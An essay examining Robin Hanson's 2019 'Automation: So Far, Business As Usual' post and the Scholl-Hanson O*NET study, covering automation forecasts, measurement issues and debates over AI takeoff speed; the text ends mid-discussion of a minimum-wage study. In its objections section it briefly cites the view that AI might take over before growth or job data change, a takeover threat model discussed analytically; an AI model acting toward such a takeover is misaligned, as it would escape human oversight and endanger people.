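# Robin Hanson's "Automation: So Far, Business As Usual" and the case against sudden disruption by AI

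## The automation alarm of 2013 to 2019 and Hanson's doubts

In December 2019 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published a short post called *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It summarised a study he had written with Keller Scholl of how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Since at least 2013 many people had claimed that an automation revolution was under way, and that automation was departing from its past trend in its amount, the jobs it destroyed or the kinds of work it reached. Hanson and Scholl looked for signs of such a revolution and found none. The post does not mention artificial intelligence. People still discuss it partly because Hanson makes a related case about AI in other writings, and restated that case in 2025. The post also rests on an idea that could apply to AI, which is that most revolutions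 grow out of gradual precursor trends, so careful measurement ought to give some warning.

### Where the 47% came from

Much of the alarm went back to an estimate in *The Future of Employment*, by Frey and Osborne (2013) of Oxford University, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Labour market analysts first filled it, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have kept it up to date since. For each occupation, O*NET has a written list of tasks and many ratings of skills, abilities, knowledge and working conditions on standard scales. Many of the scales include examples, such as the one for manual dexterity, where screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high. Frey and Osborne matched the 2010 version of the database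 to official employment and wage figures, which left them with 702 occupations.

They and a group of machine-learning researchers first read the O*NET descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They subjectively judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of each occupation's tasks, given enough data, and labeled the occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't. They then picked nine O*NET ratings to represent what computers still did badly. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces represented perception and manipulation; originality and fine arts represented creative intelligence; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

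Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model to relate the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It computes a score f for each occupation from its ratings and converts the score into a probability with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive score gives a probability near 1. They used a flexible method, a Gaussian process, which lets the effect of one rating depend on the others instead of adding them up with fixed weights. They tested the model 100 times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half. On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the simple weighted sum. They then ran it on all 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 0.7 held 47% of US jobs, and those below 0.3 held 33%.

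The check shows only that the group labelled consistently, giving similar answers for jobs with similar ratings. Nobody compared the labels with jobs that machines had already taken over, as Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stresses in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*. The probabilities are a vulnerability metric, a score based on expert judgement of how open an occupation is to future automation, so any errors in that judgement carry over into the probabilities.

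The 47% figure is also not a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and their horizon was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. But they were not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the paper they described the high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so readers understandably thought it predicted when those jobs would go.

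In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, traced most of the problems with Frey and Osborne's procedure to the initial labels. The Oxford group had marked 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, although O*NET's task list for accountants includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The group also assumed that enough data would be available, which left out the work of gathering information, a large part of what many skilled workers do. If robots' clumsiness protects jobs that need nimble hands, those jobs should have come out safer, but Frey and Osborne's results put them at greater risk. The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculated that 64% of jobs are at high risk with a threshold of 0.5, but only 31% with a threshold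 of 0.9.

Coelli and Borland also found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018. The number of personal care aides, who were high-risk on the Oxford list, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million. Across all occupations, higher risk scores were associated with slower growth, but the scores accounted for only about 2% of the variation. They had no clear additional effect once Coelli and Borland allowed for an older distinction in labour economics, between routine and non-routine work and between manual and mental work. The comparison does not refute Frey and Osborne, because five years is short compared with "a decade or two" and they had disclaimed any forecast of employment. But it removes the main reason for using their scores to predict which jobs would soon disappear.

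### From a working paper to a presidential debate

The number still circulated widely. Handel counted more than 6,800 citations of the paper by November 2020, and US government reports, including the 2016 Economic Report of the President, had used its classification. In 2018 Congress asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a strategy to understand how automation and AI were affecting employment.

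On 15 October 2019, twelve Democratic candidates for president debated in Ohio. According to the transcript at the American Presidency Project, the moderator, Erin Burnett of CNN, cited "a recent study" estimating that "about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation" within ten years, and asked six of the candidates about it. Bernie Sanders promised a federal job to everyone who lost one. WABE's *Do Robots Or Trade Threaten American Workers More?* recounts that Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, had built his campaign on the threat of automation. In the debate he offered every American $1,000 a month and pointed to 3.5 million truck drivers. Elizabeth Warren disputed the premise and blamed trade policy for most of the lost jobs. Julián Castro was willing to pilot a basic income, and Cory Booker used his first turn to talk about other things. Tulsi Gabbard sided with Yang and said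 people had good reason to fear "this automation revolution".

Burnett did not name her study. It was most likely *How machines are affecting people and places* by Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), a report from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Maxim and Muro (2019) summarized the report a month later in *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force*, writing that a quarter of the workforce faced "high" exposure to automation "in the coming decades" and that the next phases should be manageable for most workers. If Burnett meant that study, her statement on stage replaced exposure with job loss and decades with ten years. Hanson quoted her sentence in his post as an example of the claim he wanted to test.

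### Hanson against the omens

Hanson had been through one of these waves himself. In the 1980s, caught up in the excitement of the time, he left graduate school in physics and spent nine years as an AI researcher. He recalls this in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), his review of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* for the magazine *Reason*. Ford, a software engineer and businessman, expected even unintelligent, specialised robots to put most adults out of work soon. Hanson agreed that machines will probably take nearly all jobs eventually, but asked why anyone should think this was about to happen.

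One of Ford's reasons was the 47% figure. Hanson objected, four years before Coelli and Borland did, that it came mainly from labels which its authors barely explained and called subjective. (He gave the split as 30 automatable and 40 not; Coelli and Borland count 37 and 33.) Ford also pointed to stagnant wages and labour's falling share of income, for which economists have several other explanations. His remaining evidence was a series of impressive demonstrations, which Hanson thought were no more impressive, relative to what came before, than those of earlier generations.

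Ford's remaining reason was the collapsing price of computer hardware. Hanson replied that prices had fallen dramatically for seventy years while machines had displaced workers at a fairly steady rate. He inferred that jobs differ enormously in how much machine ability they require. He explained the idea in a blog post, "This Time Isn't Different", which Afflictor reproduces in part in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*. For example, if the ability that jobs require ranges over ten factors of ten, with the same number of jobs in each tenfold band, machines that improve tenfold in a decade will take over a tenth of all jobs in that decade. Exponential progress in machines would therefore change employment slowly and steadily.

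The argument works only if the jobs not yet automated are spread as evenly along the scale as those already automated. A large clump of jobs with similar demands, just beyond what current machines can do, would not show up in seventy years of data. Hanson replied that we have no particular reason to expect such a clump nearby, which is a fair starting assumption but does not rule one out.

Hanson bet on his doubts, staking $1,200 at 12 to 1 that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and $1,000 at 20 to 1 that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of US output by then. He also asked for a record of how fast automation had displaced jobs in the past, writing that an unusually high and rising rate "would be an omen worth noticing."

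In a later essay, *This AI boom will also bust*, Hanson used an analogy with plumbing. Most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones, so an invention that made every pipe cheaper could be worth a fortune, while one that helped only the largest pipes would make a spectacular demonstration but bring a modest economic gain. Hanson compared the new machine-learning methods to the second invention because he thought they needed plenty of data and skilled staff, and that most firms that thought they wanted them really needed linear regression, the fitting of a straight line, on cleaned-up data.

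He reasoned from this that if prediction technology were about to displace half of all workers, the industry selling it would have to become vastly larger in a short time, and firms trying it should already be reporting extraordinary rates of success. Instead, he heard that most attempts produced less value than the old methods would have. He thought self-driving cars were the best candidate for a big exception, but displacing most drivers within a few decades would still fall within the historical range of job automation. To clearly exceed that range, ten more occupations of that size would have to be automated in the same period.

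Hanson's argument is weakest where it relies on hearsay about firms and assumes that the technology would keep improving only the big pipes. In a LessWrong discussion of *This AI boom will also bust*, one reader asked whether more general methods, needing less supervision and less data, might replace the existing ones and so avoid a bust. Hanson himself accepts that an improvement to all pipes would have a larger effect.

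Hanson's essay reflected his view that alarm about automation recurs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with a research group that studies the future of AI, he listed booms of concern in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, the 1990s and the present, or roughly one every thirty years. Each time, he said, the main evidence was a set of demonstrations of machines doing things they could not do before. Handel lists similar episodes but explains them differently. In his table, the fears arise during economic slumps or slow recoveries, when people mistake the business cycle for a trend in technology, and a hiring boom follows. This explanation fits the earlier episodes better than the last one, since the candidates in Ohio were worrying about robots in the middle of what Handel counts as a boom. Whichever explanation is right, three false alarms are weak grounds for dismissing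 a fourth, particularly for someone who expects the fears to prove correct eventually.

### Lumpiness, and a proposal to keep watch

The interview took place on 5 September 2019, three months before the post, and contains Hanson's fullest explanation of why he expected warning before advanced AI arrived. He thought the central question was how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. If human-level AI is on average two centuries away but a single breakthrough could bring it at any moment, the chance of it arriving in any given year, including the next, is half a percent. Hanson granted that this is high enough to justify preparing now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, held a view close to this scenario, and he and Hanson had argued about it for years. If human-level AI instead requires a long accumulation of small advances,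 it might arrive 10% sooner or later than expected, but it is very unlikely to arrive next year.

Hanson drew on other fields for evidence that progress comes mostly in small steps. Citations of research papers follow much the same distribution in every discipline, and the few most-cited papers account for a small part of the total. In records going back to about 1800, the best locomotive in service improves fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps account for little of the total improvement. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, was a large jump, but he thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He also recalled an analysis that had found AlphaGo to be on trend after accounting for the computing power behind it.

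The citation evidence is the weakest of these. Hanson pointed out that by this measure mathematics is no lumpier than other fields, yet it is the field where a few powerful results seem to matter most. Citations may reflect academics' citing habits more than how knowledge grows. The deeper disagreement is about what intelligence is. Hanson thinks it is a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, so improving it means improving many things one by one. Someone who thinks intelligence has a simple core will expect a few very large discoveries, and can reply that past research found only small ones because it had not yet reached the core. Hanson told AI Impacts that his view would shift if he saw evidence that a better overall design can make a system ten or a hundred times more capable, rather than the roughly 10% he would have guessed.

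Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this estimate on asking experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come in twenty years. In the 2015 review he gave the typical answer as 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the full distance would take two to four centuries. Researchers surveyed directly about when human-level AI will arrive tend to answer forty or fifty years. Hanson distrusted those answers because the same people gave dates about twice as distant when asked when most workers would lose their jobs. He also thought people judge problems they have worked on better than they judge AI in the abstract. He acknowledged that his own sample was small and informal, and the calculation assumes a constant pace.

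When the interviewers asked Hanson what evidence might change his views, he pointed partly to work he was about to publish. At various times over twenty years, raters had scored about 800 O*NET job categories on a scale of one to five for how automated each was. He reported that mundane features of a job predicted its score fairly well and that little had changed. He wanted someone to continue the series because it might serve as a proxy for progress in AI and show a departure from trend.

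Hanson acknowledged the proxy's limits. The scores cover all kinds of automation, and most automation "has nothing to do with AI research", so someone would have to find a way to separate the two. Even then, the series would track AI's ordinary effects on business, which would help in judging when to prepare for upheaval in the labour market. It would not help with what he called "extreme tail possibilities", the sudden leap that worried Yudkowsky, because a survey of jobs can give warning only of changes slow enough to pass through workplaces first. Hanson expected the slower kind of change, so in 2019 he advised people to "set up a tracking system so that you'll find out when it's time."

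## The December 2019 study: data, method and results

Hanson's post summarised a working paper, Scholl and Hanson's *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, which they put online on 10 December 2019 and revised later that month. They tested the claim of a revolution, which they called the automation revolution hypothesis, using 1,505 ratings of how automated the 832 job types were and O\*NET's ratings of many other features of the same jobs.

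### Who rates the jobs, and how often

The automation rating comes from a single question, "how automated is your current job?" O\*NET lists a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means highly automated and 5 completely automated. Some publications rescale the rating to 0 to 100. In Business Insider's *The 12 most automated jobs in the US*, for example, a score around 50 means moderately automated, a score around 75 means highly automated, and no job had reached 100.

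Most of the ratings that Scholl and Hanson call "expert reports" come from ordinary workers. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, explain that since 2003 workers in each occupation, usually 20 to 40 of them, have filled in the questionnaire containing this question. O\*NET uses occupational experts only for small occupations whose workers are hard to reach. Labour market analysts produced the database's original ratings, so in a series that begins in 1999 the earliest ratings probably come from a different kind of rater than the later ones.

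O\*NET also doesn't survey every job every year. Each annual release has new answers for roughly a hundred occupations and repeats the old ones for the other eight hundred. Anyone who treated the releases as a yearly series would mistake these repeats for stability. Scholl and Hanson seem to have avoided this mistake, since they count only 1,505 reports, and yearly values for 832 jobs over twenty years would number more than 16,000. For the other job features, they interpolated between readings.

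The study's 1,505 reports on 832 jobs average only about 1.8 per job. According to Freeman and colleagues, by 2019 O\*NET had rated most jobs twice, some once and some three times, at irregular intervals. Each job's first report has no earlier one to compare it with, so the study contains at most 673 before-and-after comparisons. For most jobs, "change over two decades" is therefore the difference between two surveys that may be much less than two decades apart.

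Each of those differences is also noisy. If 30 workers answer and their answers typically differ from the average by one point, the average is uncertain by about 0.18 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.26. These errors mostly cancel in the mean change across hundreds of jobs, but they make it much harder to tell which particular jobs became more automated.

The job categories change too. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023), which also uses O\*NET to track changes within occupations, limits most of its analysis of skill change to 2010 through 2017. The official list of occupations changed from 2018 onwards. A series that runs to 2019 therefore includes this change, and merging or splitting occupations can look like a change in the work itself.

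### What the automated jobs have in common

Four of the seven questions in Hanson's post concern which jobs are more automated than others, and whether the pattern has changed. He and Scholl began with pay and employment, which basic theory suggests should matter. Presumably, designing a machine costs about the same however many people it replaces, so there is most to gain from automating jobs that employ many people at high wages. Both factors predicted automation in the direction basic theory implies.

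They then tried two vulnerability metrics, which neither the post nor the paper's abstract names. One is probably Frey and Osborne's probability of computerisation, the source of the 47% figure. The other may be "Suitability for Machine Learning" from *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, which scores 18,156 O\*NET tasks against a rubric for what machine learning can do.

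Both metrics predicted how automated jobs already were, which is slightly awkward because they were meant to identify the jobs that a new technology will reach next. *What Can Machines Learn* concludes that machine learning affects different occupations from earlier waves of automation. If that is right, its scores should predict little about which jobs were automated earlier. A metric that tracks past automation may be measuring suitability for older kinds of automation rather than for machine learning.

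Pay, employment and the two metrics together account for only about 15% of the variation in automation ratings (an R² of about 0.15). The 25 most useful O\*NET features together account for about 55%. Once Scholl and Hanson included those 25, the earlier factors added little, with the possible exception of education, which had not seemed to matter before.

The strongest predictor of automation was Pace Determined By Speed Of Equipment. Others included the importance of repeating the same tasks, work in a controlled indoor environment and the wearing of common safety equipment. Variety, creative thinking and physical closeness to other people predicted less automation. The authors interpret these patterns as signs of traditional mechanical automation, which works best where tasks are repetitive and surroundings are calm. Most of their interpretations are sensible, but they supplied them after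 seeing the results, and some look stretched. For example, they explain the link between automation and frequent letters and memos by saying that memos in such jobs tend to be short and standardised.

The jump from 0.15 to 0.55 is also less impressive than it looks. The same workers rate both how automated their job is and whether equipment sets their pace, in the same questionnaire. Someone who thinks of the job as tending a machine will probably give both a high score. The two questions are also close in meaning, so the strongest predictor partly measures the thing it predicts. Pay and employment data come from outside the questionnaire and don't have this overlap.

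Picking the best 25 features from a long list also improves the fit somewhat by chance. The Overcoming Bias post mentions 153 other job features, while the revised abstract, dated 27 December, has 251. With 251 unrelated random features and 1,505 independent reports, the best 25 would give an R² of roughly 0.07, or about 0.13 if repeat ratings of a job added no new information. Both values are too small to explain the study's 0.55.

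For the hypothesis, the more important result is that the best predictors of automation did not change significantly over the two decades. If a new kind of machine had begun to take over creative or mathematical work, creative thinking should have become a weaker predictor of low automation. This is the study's most reliable evidence because it compares jobs with one another, so the pattern would stay the same even if every rater became stricter by the same amount. However, a change would show up only if the new machines had reached enough jobs by 2019 to affect a model of all 832.

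### More suitable jobs, flat ratings

The average automation rating did not change significantly either. Taken alone, this looks like the simplest evidence against a revolution, but it fits poorly with another of the paper's results. Over the same period, job features shifted in ways that made jobs more suitable for automation, by enough to raise the average rating by about a third of a standard deviation. (The standard deviation here measures how widely ratings differ between jobs. If they follow a bell curve, a rise of a third of one would carry a job from the middle of the ranking to about the 63rd percentile.)

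A simple version of the model shows the problem. Let a job's rating be

A = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₅x₂₅,

where the x's are its features, the b's are the weights on them and c is a constant. Scholl and Hanson found that the weights stayed about the same while the features moved in directions that increase A. The average rating should therefore have gone up. Since it didn't, the constant must have fallen by about a third of a standard deviation, cancelling the rise.

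One possible cause is rating drift, a change over time in what raters mean by a given score. Suppose that a third of a standard deviation is 0.2 points on the five-point scale. If one worker in five now answers "moderately automated" about a job that a similar worker in 1999 would have called "highly automated", the average falls by 0.2 points, which cancels the rise. This is easy to imagine because people stop thinking of a machine as automation once every office has one. The scale does little to prevent drift because it has only verbal labels, without the concrete examples that O\*NET gives for manual dexterity.

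Scholl and Hanson acknowledged this difficulty, writing that "we can't exclude the possibility of drifting standards in expert reports", and that if standards did drift, "automation may have increased greatly during this period". A third of a standard deviation is only the part of the rise that the job features would predict. If raters' standards moved further than that, the true increase was larger, and the ratings put no limit on it.

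The automation scores could stay flat even if the meaning of words had not drifted, because workers rate their current jobs, and when a machine takes over part of a job, the worker keeps the rest. A bank teller who stops counting out cash and spends the day advising customers might truthfully report a less automated job than before, even though the branch has far more machines. The likely switch from analysts' ratings to workers' ratings early in the series could also have moved the scores. Workers' ratings of other job features may have drifted too, in which case the shift towards suitability might be partly an illusion.

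In Freeman and colleagues' sample, the share of workers who called their job highly or completely automated fell from 17.4% in 2005 to 14.3% in 2015. Nearly all of the fall came from lower ratings within the same occupations rather than from people moving out of automated ones. These occupations are unlikely to have become less automated in that decade, so it seems that either workers' standards for calling a job automated drifted, or workers were left with the tasks that had not been automated, as bank tellers were.

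However, the share of workers whose pace depended heavily on equipment also fell, from 18.6% to 16.5%. That question doesn't use the word "automated", so a change in the meaning of the word can't explain the fall, and old-fashioned mechanical automation may really have retreated a little. It also means that, in this sample, Scholl and Hanson's strongest predictor moved away from automation. Their shift towards suitability must then have come from other features, or from jobs and years that Freeman and colleagues did not cover. (They had 371 occupations, with about 60% of US employment, and gave larger occupations more weight.)

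Hanson thought the shift was real and the most interesting surprise in the data. On 13 December he offered an explanation in *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson 2019), which compares automation to settlers spreading across a continent. Settlers mostly clear land near existing settlements, where they can sell crops and buy supplies. Similarly, he suggested, a task becomes easier to automate once machines do the tasks next to it, because its inputs arrive in a more standard form, the information it needs is already recorded in a fixed format, and its surroundings are more controlled. Automation could then keep spreading for decades without any new technology, as people slowly apply existing technology to one task after another.

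This would explain why suitability rose while its predictors stayed the same, and it fits the leading role of equipment that sets the pace of work. But Hanson devised it to explain a result he already had, and the study did not measure which tasks are neighbours. One could test the idea by checking whether suitability rose first in jobs that exchange work with recently automated jobs.

The analogy also allows for sudden progress. When a reader raised the possibility of such progress after many failures, Hanson agreed that uneven ground could make the spread more lumpy, as when settlers cross a mountain range and find good land on the far side. The good land corresponds to a large group of similar jobs, and Hanson's case against Martin Ford had assumed that no such group lay just beyond what machines could already do.

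### Pay, employment and a reassurance to workers

Scholl and Hanson also found that changes in a job's automation did not predict changes in its pay or employment. Of the six terms they tested, only one was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment grows with automation. That result deserves little weight, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no effect at all.

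The finding of no effect is also uncertain, because noise in an explanatory variable makes its estimated effect smaller than its real effect. If the true changes in automation varied between jobs by about as much as the survey noise in the earlier example (0.26 points), the analysis would recover only about half of any real effect on pay.

Comparing jobs with one another can also miss losses that spread across occupations. If machines displace warehouse workers who then compete for work as cleaners and drivers, pay may fall in all three occupations, including the two where nothing was automated. A comparison between them would show little difference, even though workers in all three were worse off.

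Hanson and Scholl also found that pay and employment tended to move in the same direction. Both tend to rise when employers want more of some kind of worker, whereas employment rises and pay falls when more people offer to do the work. Changes in demand therefore seem to have mattered more than changes in supply, though the pattern was weaker in jobs where automation increased. Education levels rose in jobs where demand for labour was falling, which Hanson read as a sign that employers short of workers become less strict about qualifications. Neither finding supports the claim that machines were driving people out of work, but neither is much evidence for or against a revolution in automation.

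In the post, Hanson concludes that the results give "little support" to claims that an unusually large increase in automation would bring large net declines in pay or employment. The revised abstract goes further and suggests that "workers have little to fear if such a revolution does come".

The study found no sign of an automation revolution in its data, so its results show only how pay and employment responded to ordinary automation. That response was mild, but it is weak evidence about how they would respond to much faster change. A worker whose job becomes slightly more automated over ten years can usually adapt or move to similar work. If machines learned to do most of the similar work too, moving to it would no longer be an option.

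### The journal version and the missing headlines

The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Economics Letters* in August 2020. Hanson and Scholl had to compress it heavily. In the new abstract, which Hanson counts at 40 words, they report that changes in automation did not predict changes in wages or employment. They left out the earlier sentence about workers having little to fear.

Hanson announced the publication in a more combative post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*. Unlike the 2019 post, it linked the study to AI. He wrote that the media had been close to screaming about job losses from new AI, especially deep learning, and that the paper suggested this whole story was wrong, "at least so far". He argued that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology should change how much automation there is, how fast it grows and which jobs it reaches.

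He also stated some results more strongly than before. The working paper's "no significant change" in what predicts automation became "no change whatsoever" in the kinds of jobs more likely to be automated, which is more than a statistical test can establish. He kept the warning about drift, now saying that "language habits may be masking such changes" in the overall level of automation. He also allowed that automation might have affected narrow groups, such as jobs that use robots, in ways too small to show up across the whole economy.

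He was mostly irritated with journalists. He complained that the paper had received "zero media attention", although it contradicted claims that journalists constantly repeated. He doubted that peer review would help, since most of the alarming papers had made the news before going through it. He thought the media cover hype and ignore people who deflate it, unless those people are prestigious enough.

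Scholl and Hanson's paper did get little attention. The working paper's download page later showed 1,438 downloads, one mention in the news and four on blogs. In April 2022 Hanson listed three citations for the journal article on his CV, while Handel had counted thousands for Frey and Osborne. Hanson's explanation for the neglect is harder to check, because other differences between the papers could also account for it. Frey and Osborne had a seven-year start and a striking number that fits in a headline, while Scholl and Hanson had found no change in a survey average and had warned readers that the average might be hiding one.

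## What the job data could and could not say about AI, 2020 to 2022

Scholl and Hanson asked whether an automation revolution had begun by 2019. People who worry about AI mostly want to know whether one is coming, which is a different question. The argument in Hanson's post has four steps:

1. Most revolutions grow out of gradual precursor trends.
2. An automation revolution should therefore show up as a departure from trend in how automated jobs are, in related job losses, or in which kinds of jobs are more automated.
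3. Ratings of 832 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019 show no such departure.
4. So no automation revolution is under way yet, or at least none that has reached this sort of data.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged that a revolution might have begun without noticeably affecting the ratings yet, and that further tracking might reveal it.

The post does not forecast that AI will not suddenly transform the economy soon. That forecast assumes that AI progress is not lumpy, meaning that it does not come in a few large jumps, and that AI still has a long way to go, since even smooth progress would get there soon if little remained to be done. Hanson asserted both to AI Impacts, saying "we know we're not close, and we know that progress is not that lumpy." He based these claims on the history of innovation and the opinions of experienced researchers, not on the job ratings, so the forecast could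 be wrong even if the study is right in every detail.

### How much a flat trend should lower the odds

An invented example shows how much depends on these extra premises. Imagine someone who in 2019 gives a 25% chance to an automation revolution in the next fifteen years, and who then learns that the job data show nothing unusual. Assume that the data would certainly look like that if no revolution were coming. If one is coming, they would look like that with some probability m, the chance that a real revolution is still invisible at this stage. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a revolution is

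P = 0.25m / (0.25m + 0.75).

If a revolution would stay invisible 80% of the time, P is 0.20/0.95, or about 21%. Out of 100 possible worlds, 25 have a revolution on the way, and 20 of those look quiet. The other 75 all look quiet too, so a revolution is on the way in 20 of the 95 quiet worlds. If a revolution would stay invisible only 20% of the time, P is 0.05/0.80, or about 6%.

The same flat data can leave a forecast almost unchanged or cut it to a quarter, depending on m. Someone who expects AI to advance by a sudden leap will put m close to 1 and learn almost nothing from the study, while someone who shares Hanson's view of progress will put it much lower. They can therefore still disagree about the future even if they accept every number in the paper.

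A revolution due in 2021 would probably have produced more signs by 2019 than one due in 2034, so the flat data should lower the odds of an early revolution more than those of a late one. Rating drift also raises m, because it could have hidden a real increase in automation.

### Objections and replies

Few critics addressed the paper directly. Most of the objections below come from a wider debate about how to forecast AI, and for some, the best reply is one Hanson could have made but didn't.

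Firms had barely deployed deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, by the time the ratings ended. The ratings also lagged behind the work they described, because O\*NET renews only about a ninth of them each year. If it updated occupations at an even rate, the average occupation's latest rating in 2019 would have been four or five years old, and much of the "recent" data would describe work in about 2014 or 2015.

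Hanson replies that he was answering people who said a deep learning revolution had already started. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he rejected that claim only "so far". This is a good answer to the journalists he was complaining about, but it doesn't help forecast what deep learning would do once firms had deployed it.

Averages over all occupations can also hide large changes in a few. If 20 of the 832 job types had each become more automated by a full point on the five-point scale, the average would have risen by only 0.024 points. Hanson concedes this for jobs that use robots, and he can fairly say that a change in 20 job types is not a revolution. But his argument depends on noticing precursor trends, and one might well begin in that few job types. The average can therefore show that a revolution has arrived, but it gives little early warning.

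A deeper objection is that gradual progress in AI could have sudden economic effects. Summers-Stay and Erusian (2019), in *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?*, concluded that AI should not cause mass unemployment until automation outpaces the creation of new jobs. They had started on opposite sides of the question. They wrote that "the economy will break" once AI learns unfamiliar work as quickly and cheaply as people do. Until then, displaced workers move to other work and the statistics look normal, no matter how close the threshold is.

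Hanson's own account of human origins is similar. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in abilities such as watching and copying others carried humans past a threshold where they could accumulate culture, after which they advanced rapidly. He meant this as evidence against a large leap in brain design. But in his account small improvements also had enormous consequences, so steady gains in ability do not guarantee that the effects will be gradual.

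Hanson's best reply is that there is no single threshold for automating jobs, because each job involves many small, messy problems that machines must solve separately. He pointed out that computers passed the cockroach in raw computing power long ago and still can't do everything a cockroach does. He acknowledged that things look different to someone who thinks existing machine-learning systems could do basically everything given enough size, data and computing power. The job ratings were not evidence for either view.

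Employers may also be slow to use AI for tasks it can already do. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff, the period in which AI becomes extremely capable, from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. By this measure, takeoff could be well advanced before most employers had changed anything. A reader of Hanson's follow-up post gave a small example of the gap between capability and use. He had worked for years on automating jobs, including those of air traffic controllers and genome analysts, and wrote that people who felt threatened had stopped every one of his projects.

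Hanson thought the gap would be short once machines were cheaper than people at nearly everything. "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" he told AI Impacts. If the gap is long, workers at least get some warning between the demonstration and the layoffs. That warning doesn't help with dangers that arise inside a laboratory before anyone sells the system.

The last objection is that economic statistics may move too late to give warning of these dangers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued against using economic growth to judge how close or how fast an AI transformation is. One definition he criticized was that of a "slow takeoff" by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year,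 which would be obvious. Kokotajlo thought AI might take over before growth accelerated at all. His argument concerned total output, but it applies at least as strongly to job ratings that O\*NET updates every few years.

Even Christiano's gradual version does not imply that job data should have looked unusual in 2019. When he and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speeds in September 2021, Yudkowsky remarked that slow-takeoff views usually place AI's large impact after that year. Flat job data in 2019 are therefore as consistent with a slow takeoff that had not yet started as with a sudden one.

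Hanson answered the worry that warnings would come too late by arguing that trouble normally appears on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent and local, so people can learn from them without having foreseen them. He expected most problems with AI to be like this, and thought that people who worried about AI risk overestimated the chance of a sudden, concentrated takeoff, though he did not put it at zero. His argument supports watching for AI accidents and misuse, but it does little to defend job ratings as a warning system, because a small accident in one firm would not change them.

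### McCluskey on the AI boom

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, partly disagreed with Hanson in *Another AI Winter?* (2019), published twelve days after the working paper went online. It does not mention the jobs study. It responds to Hanson's claim that the current AI boom was much like earlier ones, and to a prediction made at a conference. McCluskey reported the prediction, with a note that it was not exact, as a 20% fall in the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, within a year.

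McCluskey agreed that many companies were looking into AI "cluelessly", with no plan to do much more than simple statistics could. He guessed that this small bubble had peaked, along with the hype aimed at the public. But he expected DeepMind to keep growing, though more slowly, and he thought driverless cars were close to taking off. He said Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI confused him because it was so far outside the patterns he knew.

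He thought the amount of computing power AI researchers used was a much more important measure. It had grown at an obviously unsustainable rate for seven years, so he expected slower progress, but he was willing to bet that researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. He gave a 10% chance that AI as a whole would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the result would be ambiguous.

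McCluskey mostly looked at the money, researchers and computing power going into AI. These figures change before offices and factories do, so they can give earlier warning than job ratings. They are also easier to misread, because investors can put a lot of money into a technology that never becomes profitable. Hanson's study measured something closer to what people fear, but with a longer delay.

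### Low-wage jobs after the financial crisis

Aaronson and Phelan (2020) studied the same two decades with different data. In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, they found that the automation of low-wage jobs had accelerated since the 2008 financial crisis, a finding that seems to contradict Scholl and Hanson. They had prepared an earlier version for a Brookings conference on 12 December 2019, two days after Scholl and Hanson posted their paper.

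They had no direct measure of automation, since nationally representative data on what American firms spend on it do not exist. Instead they looked at what happened when states raised their minimum wage. A higher minimum makes low-paid workers more expensive relative to machines. If employers respond by automating, routine jobs should shrink compared with other low-paid jobs in the same state. Aaronson and Phelan followed employment by occupation and state over four-year periods and estimated, in simplified form,

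change in ln(employment) = β × change in ln(minimum wage) × routineness + other terms,

where routineness is measured in standard deviations and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the changes into approximate percentages. The other terms allow for differences between states, years and occupations and for the long decline of routine work.

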